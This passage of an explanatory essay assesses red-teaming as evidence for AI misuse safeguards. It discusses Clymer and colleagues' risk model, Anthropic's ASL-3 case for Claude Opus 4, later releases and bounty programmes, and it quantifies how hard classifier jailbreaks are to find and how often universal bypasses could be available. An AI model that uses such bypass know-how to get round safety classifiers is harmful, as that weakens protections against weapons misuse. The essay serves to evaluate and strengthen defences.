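In an example with invented numbers, a project needs 120 answers, and people who get all of them succeed 10% of the time. With an unguarded assistant, the project gets three answers a day and takes 40 days. With safeguards, it takes 100. Of 20 attempts a year, 30% would last 40 days and 5% would last 100, so the unguarded assistant leads to 0.6 successes a year and the guarded one to 0.1. If 0.05 would have happened without the assistant, the safeguards reduce its contribution from 0.55 to 0.05 successes a year.

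Now suppose 20% of the attempts would last 100 days. The guarded assistant then contributes 0.35 successes a year, seven times as many, although the red-team results are the same. Nobody can test how many people would pursue a plan to cause mass harm for 100 days, so the developer has to survey experts. If the experts' estimates are uncertain, the final estimate will be uncertain too, however precisely the developer measures attack difficulty.

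Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They say some of its assumptions are false, but that a developer can make each one conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. One assumption is that novices make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, though they might concentrate on the questions that are easiest to get answered. Another is that attempts are independent, which is doubtful if everyone uses the same published jailbreak.

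In a simulation of a published jailbreak, the safeguards suddenly stop working altogether. The risk rises gradually because people who have just gained access still need time to carry out their projects. With the example settings, the risk takes three months to pass the threshold. A developer who promises to respond within one month, if necessary by restricting access, would therefore act in time.

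This is a good reason to include response time in the decision, but the three-month figure depends on the simulation's settings. The simulation also assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't change how many people make an attempt or when they start, though a widely publicised one might attract many more people. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the argument works poorly for harms that need only a few requests or a few days, and leave those as an open problem.

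### Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic made an argument of this kind for releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It released the model with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which its policy then required for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed these protections, but applied them as a precaution because it could not rule that out.

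The policy required red-teaming to show that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to get such help consistently. Anthropic interpreted the overall standard as requiring it to identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles along them. It considered a numerical target but rejected it because it saw no solid statistics for calculating the risk of catastrophe.

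The main evidence on human effort came from the public contest. Each of the four successful contestants needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50. But Anthropic doesn't give a minimum number of hours it would have accepted, so it isn't clear from the published argument whether the company would still have released the model if the average had been 20.

The 50-hour figure also covers only people who succeeded. Anthropic uses it to judge its standing bounty, calculating that a top reward of $26,000 pays a skilled red-teamer $520 an hour. But across everyone in the contest, each success took about 925 hours, which would lower the expected reward to $28 an hour. The $520 rate applies only to people who can be confident of succeeding.

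Anthropic acknowledges that these hours were measured on a different system from the one it deployed. The production classifiers were smaller than those in the contest and had a lower target for false positives, both of which could make them easier to beat. To compare the two systems, Anthropic replayed successful attacks from an earlier bounty programme. The release candidate stopped 98.3% of them, compared with 93.1% for the system that had resisted thousands of hours of attack.

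That comparison is reassuring about known attacks but not new ones, because nobody had written the replayed attacks to beat the release candidate. Red-teamers also attacked pre-release versions and found several methods that extracted relevant information. Anthropic reports that it had effective fixes for all of them but does not say how many hours this testing took.

Anthropic also tested how much a successful jailbreak helps an attacker. It gave 24 people with scientific training but no biology experience up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight also had a model without safeguards, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. The group with the jailbreak did no better than the group with only internet search, although it had an extra day because of technical problems. The group with the unguarded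 model did significantly better than both.

This trial is more useful than another count of successful attacks because it measures how much a bypass helps someone who can't check the answers. But it had only eight people per group, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and it tested only one jailbreak. Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks would be as harmless.

The contest results are less reassuring. On seven of the eight questions, the jailbroken answers averaged 59% to 75% of the unguarded model's score, and on the other they scored slightly higher than the unguarded model, although Anthropic describes the unguarded model's scores as consistently much higher. Contestants also moved on as soon as they passed, so they had no reason to seek more detail.

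### One day in five to ten

The rest of Anthropic's argument is about how jailbreaks are shared and how quickly the company can respond. It considered the greatest danger to be a highly effective universal jailbreak that anyone could find with an internet search. It expected such jailbreaks to be available on "1 day out of 5–10, or less", and said it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days.

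The formula for public bypasses gives how often new ones could appear without exceeding that forecast. A new jailbreak could appear every five to ten days if each fix takes one day, but only about every 45 to 95 days if each fix takes ten. The contest produced one universal jailbreak in a week from about 3,700 hours of work. If people kept up that effort and success rate, one would be available about 13% of the time with one-day fixes and 76% with ten-day fixes.

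This example assumes more attacker effort than usual, since most weeks have no contest with cash prizes. Anthropic also expected limited interest in jailbreaks for these subjects, because few legitimate users need the blocked information and those who do can apply for an exemption. But the success rate is based on a single universal jailbreak, so the true frequency could be much higher or lower.

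The evidence that fixes work comes from a test on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming. Anthropic generated variations on attacks from the first half of the red-teaming period and trained a new classifier on them. On attacks from the second half, the success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. However, the false positive rate on a set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation one to two hours, though deployment could take days.

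The second-half attackers were not facing the new classifier, so they could not adapt to it. The test shows that a developer can quickly block variations on known attacks, but not how long it would then take someone to find a new attack. The patching model's assumption that *D* stays the same after a fix therefore remains untested. *D* could rise because the easy weaknesses are gone, or fall because attackers have learned how the filter works.

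Even if a jailbreak is available one day in every five to ten, as forecast, the possible harm depends on how long an attacker needs it. Anthropic assumed that an attacker needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, so brief access would be of limited use. It acknowledged some uncertainty, since someone might get most of a plan in a short time and carry it out later without the model. If so, a classifier that can be jailbroken only a few days each month protects against very little.

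Anthropic argued that an attacker would have to find a secret jailbreak well before all the bounty participants, independent researchers and people who post jailbreaks online, which it considered unlikely. Attack difficulty offers no protection against someone who steals the model's weights or gets access through a customer exempt from the filters, and Anthropic relied on other security measures for those cases.

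Anthropic judged from this evidence that the safeguards met its standard. It was probably right that universal jailbreaks had become much harder to obtain, because almost anyone could obtain them before. Whether the remaining risk was acceptable is a separate question, and a qualitative standard leaves it largely to the company's judgement.

### Releases in 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic was deciding how to release much more capable models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A developer who isn't confident in a filter can thus vary who has access instead of choosing between releasing everything and releasing nothing.

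Three weeks later, on 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company treated the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones. It applied the same expanded biological safeguards as for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the outside organisations that tested the model before release, but their involvement alone doesn't show how much time anyone spent attacking the filters.

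Anthropic found the new cybersecurity safeguards about as robust as those on Fable 5.1, and it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. It still chose a wider safety margin because of the model's capabilities, as a temporary measure while it worked on reducing false positives.

The wider margin noticeably affects users. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that most cybersecurity tasks go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and that Anthropic planned to give verified security professionals broader access. Anthropic was therefore accepting many more false positives to protect against attacks it might not have found. This is a sensible response to an uncertain difficulty figure, and a developer can relax the margin later if testing goes well.

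A comparison with an earlier model can be a weak basis for a decision. If the new model can do more damage, a filter that is only as hard to beat as the last one leaves a higher risk. Finding no critical-severity jailbreaks gives a lower bound on *D* only if one knows how many hours people spent looking, how skilled they were, and what counts as critical.

OpenAI also pays people to look for universal jailbreaks. *GPT 5.5*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company's announcement of a bounty programme for GPT-5.5 that researchers could join by invitation or application. Mowshowitz saw a slight regression from the previous model in OpenAI's jailbreak results. He thought the published tests as a whole were "pretty thin" and doubted that they would reveal new dangerous capabilities.

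### Relying on red-teaming

The best reason to rely on red-teaming is that no other test directly measures what happens when attackers respond to the filter. Replaying old attacks can't measure this, and the results can differ greatly, as they did when Xin and colleagues adapted an automated attack to a moderation filter. A developer who ignored red-teaming because of its flaws would have to base the deployment decision on evidence that is worse in this respect.

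Testers may be weaker than the attackers of most concern. A bounty of a few tens of thousands of dollars won't attract everyone, and an organisation seriously planning harm could spend more. Testers also can't legally use some methods, such as stolen accounts.

Developers can partly compensate by helping the testers. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how Anthropic gave government red-teamers early versions of its safeguards and several model configurations, including completely unprotected ones. Anthropic found that deeper access led to more sophisticated discoveries. These testers may need less time than an equally skilled outside attacker, who would normally have none of this access.

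Clymer and colleagues require that red-teamers be more competent on average than individual novices, and at least as well resourced. That standard is reasonable if each novice works alone. But if novices can download an expert's jailbreak, the red team needs to be as skilled as the best person who publishes one. For this reason, Clymer and colleagues want red-teamers to search the internet for jailbreaks throughout the deployment, and even buy them on black markets. This search would still miss jailbreaks that an expert shares only with a small group.

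Failing to find a bypass also doesn't show that none exists. Even if the success rate is constant, testers would have to work for 1.2 million hours without finding a bypass to be 95% confident that the 100 attackers above have at most a 1% chance of producing one. At $50 an hour, this would cost $60 million, and the attackers' tools would have changed long before the test was over.

No developer can realistically meet that standard by testing before release. A more defensible claim is that testers have made bypasses rare enough, and that the developer will detect and fix the rest before they do much harm. Under this claim, a single missed bypass doesn't refute the safety case, though slow detection might.

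The developer should then test detection as carefully as the filter. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* lists this among its aims. Suppose participants find 20 working bypasses and the monitoring system independently detects 15 of them. The estimated miss rate is 25%, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 49%. The developer should treat this estimate as optimistic, because malicious users might be better at avoiding detection than bounty participants, who lose nothing by being noticed.

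Even with continuous testing, the developer must decide what result is good enough. When the same company builds the filter, tests it and benefits from the release, a vague threshold makes it easy to accept any result. The company could reduce this problem by publishing, before testing starts, who will attack the filter, for how many hours, and what result would stop the release. Under its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic was to specify in advance what evidence would show that a system was within the accepted risk range. Its forecast of one day in five to ten comes closest to a number that outsiders could check, if the company publishes how often such jailbreaks were actually available.
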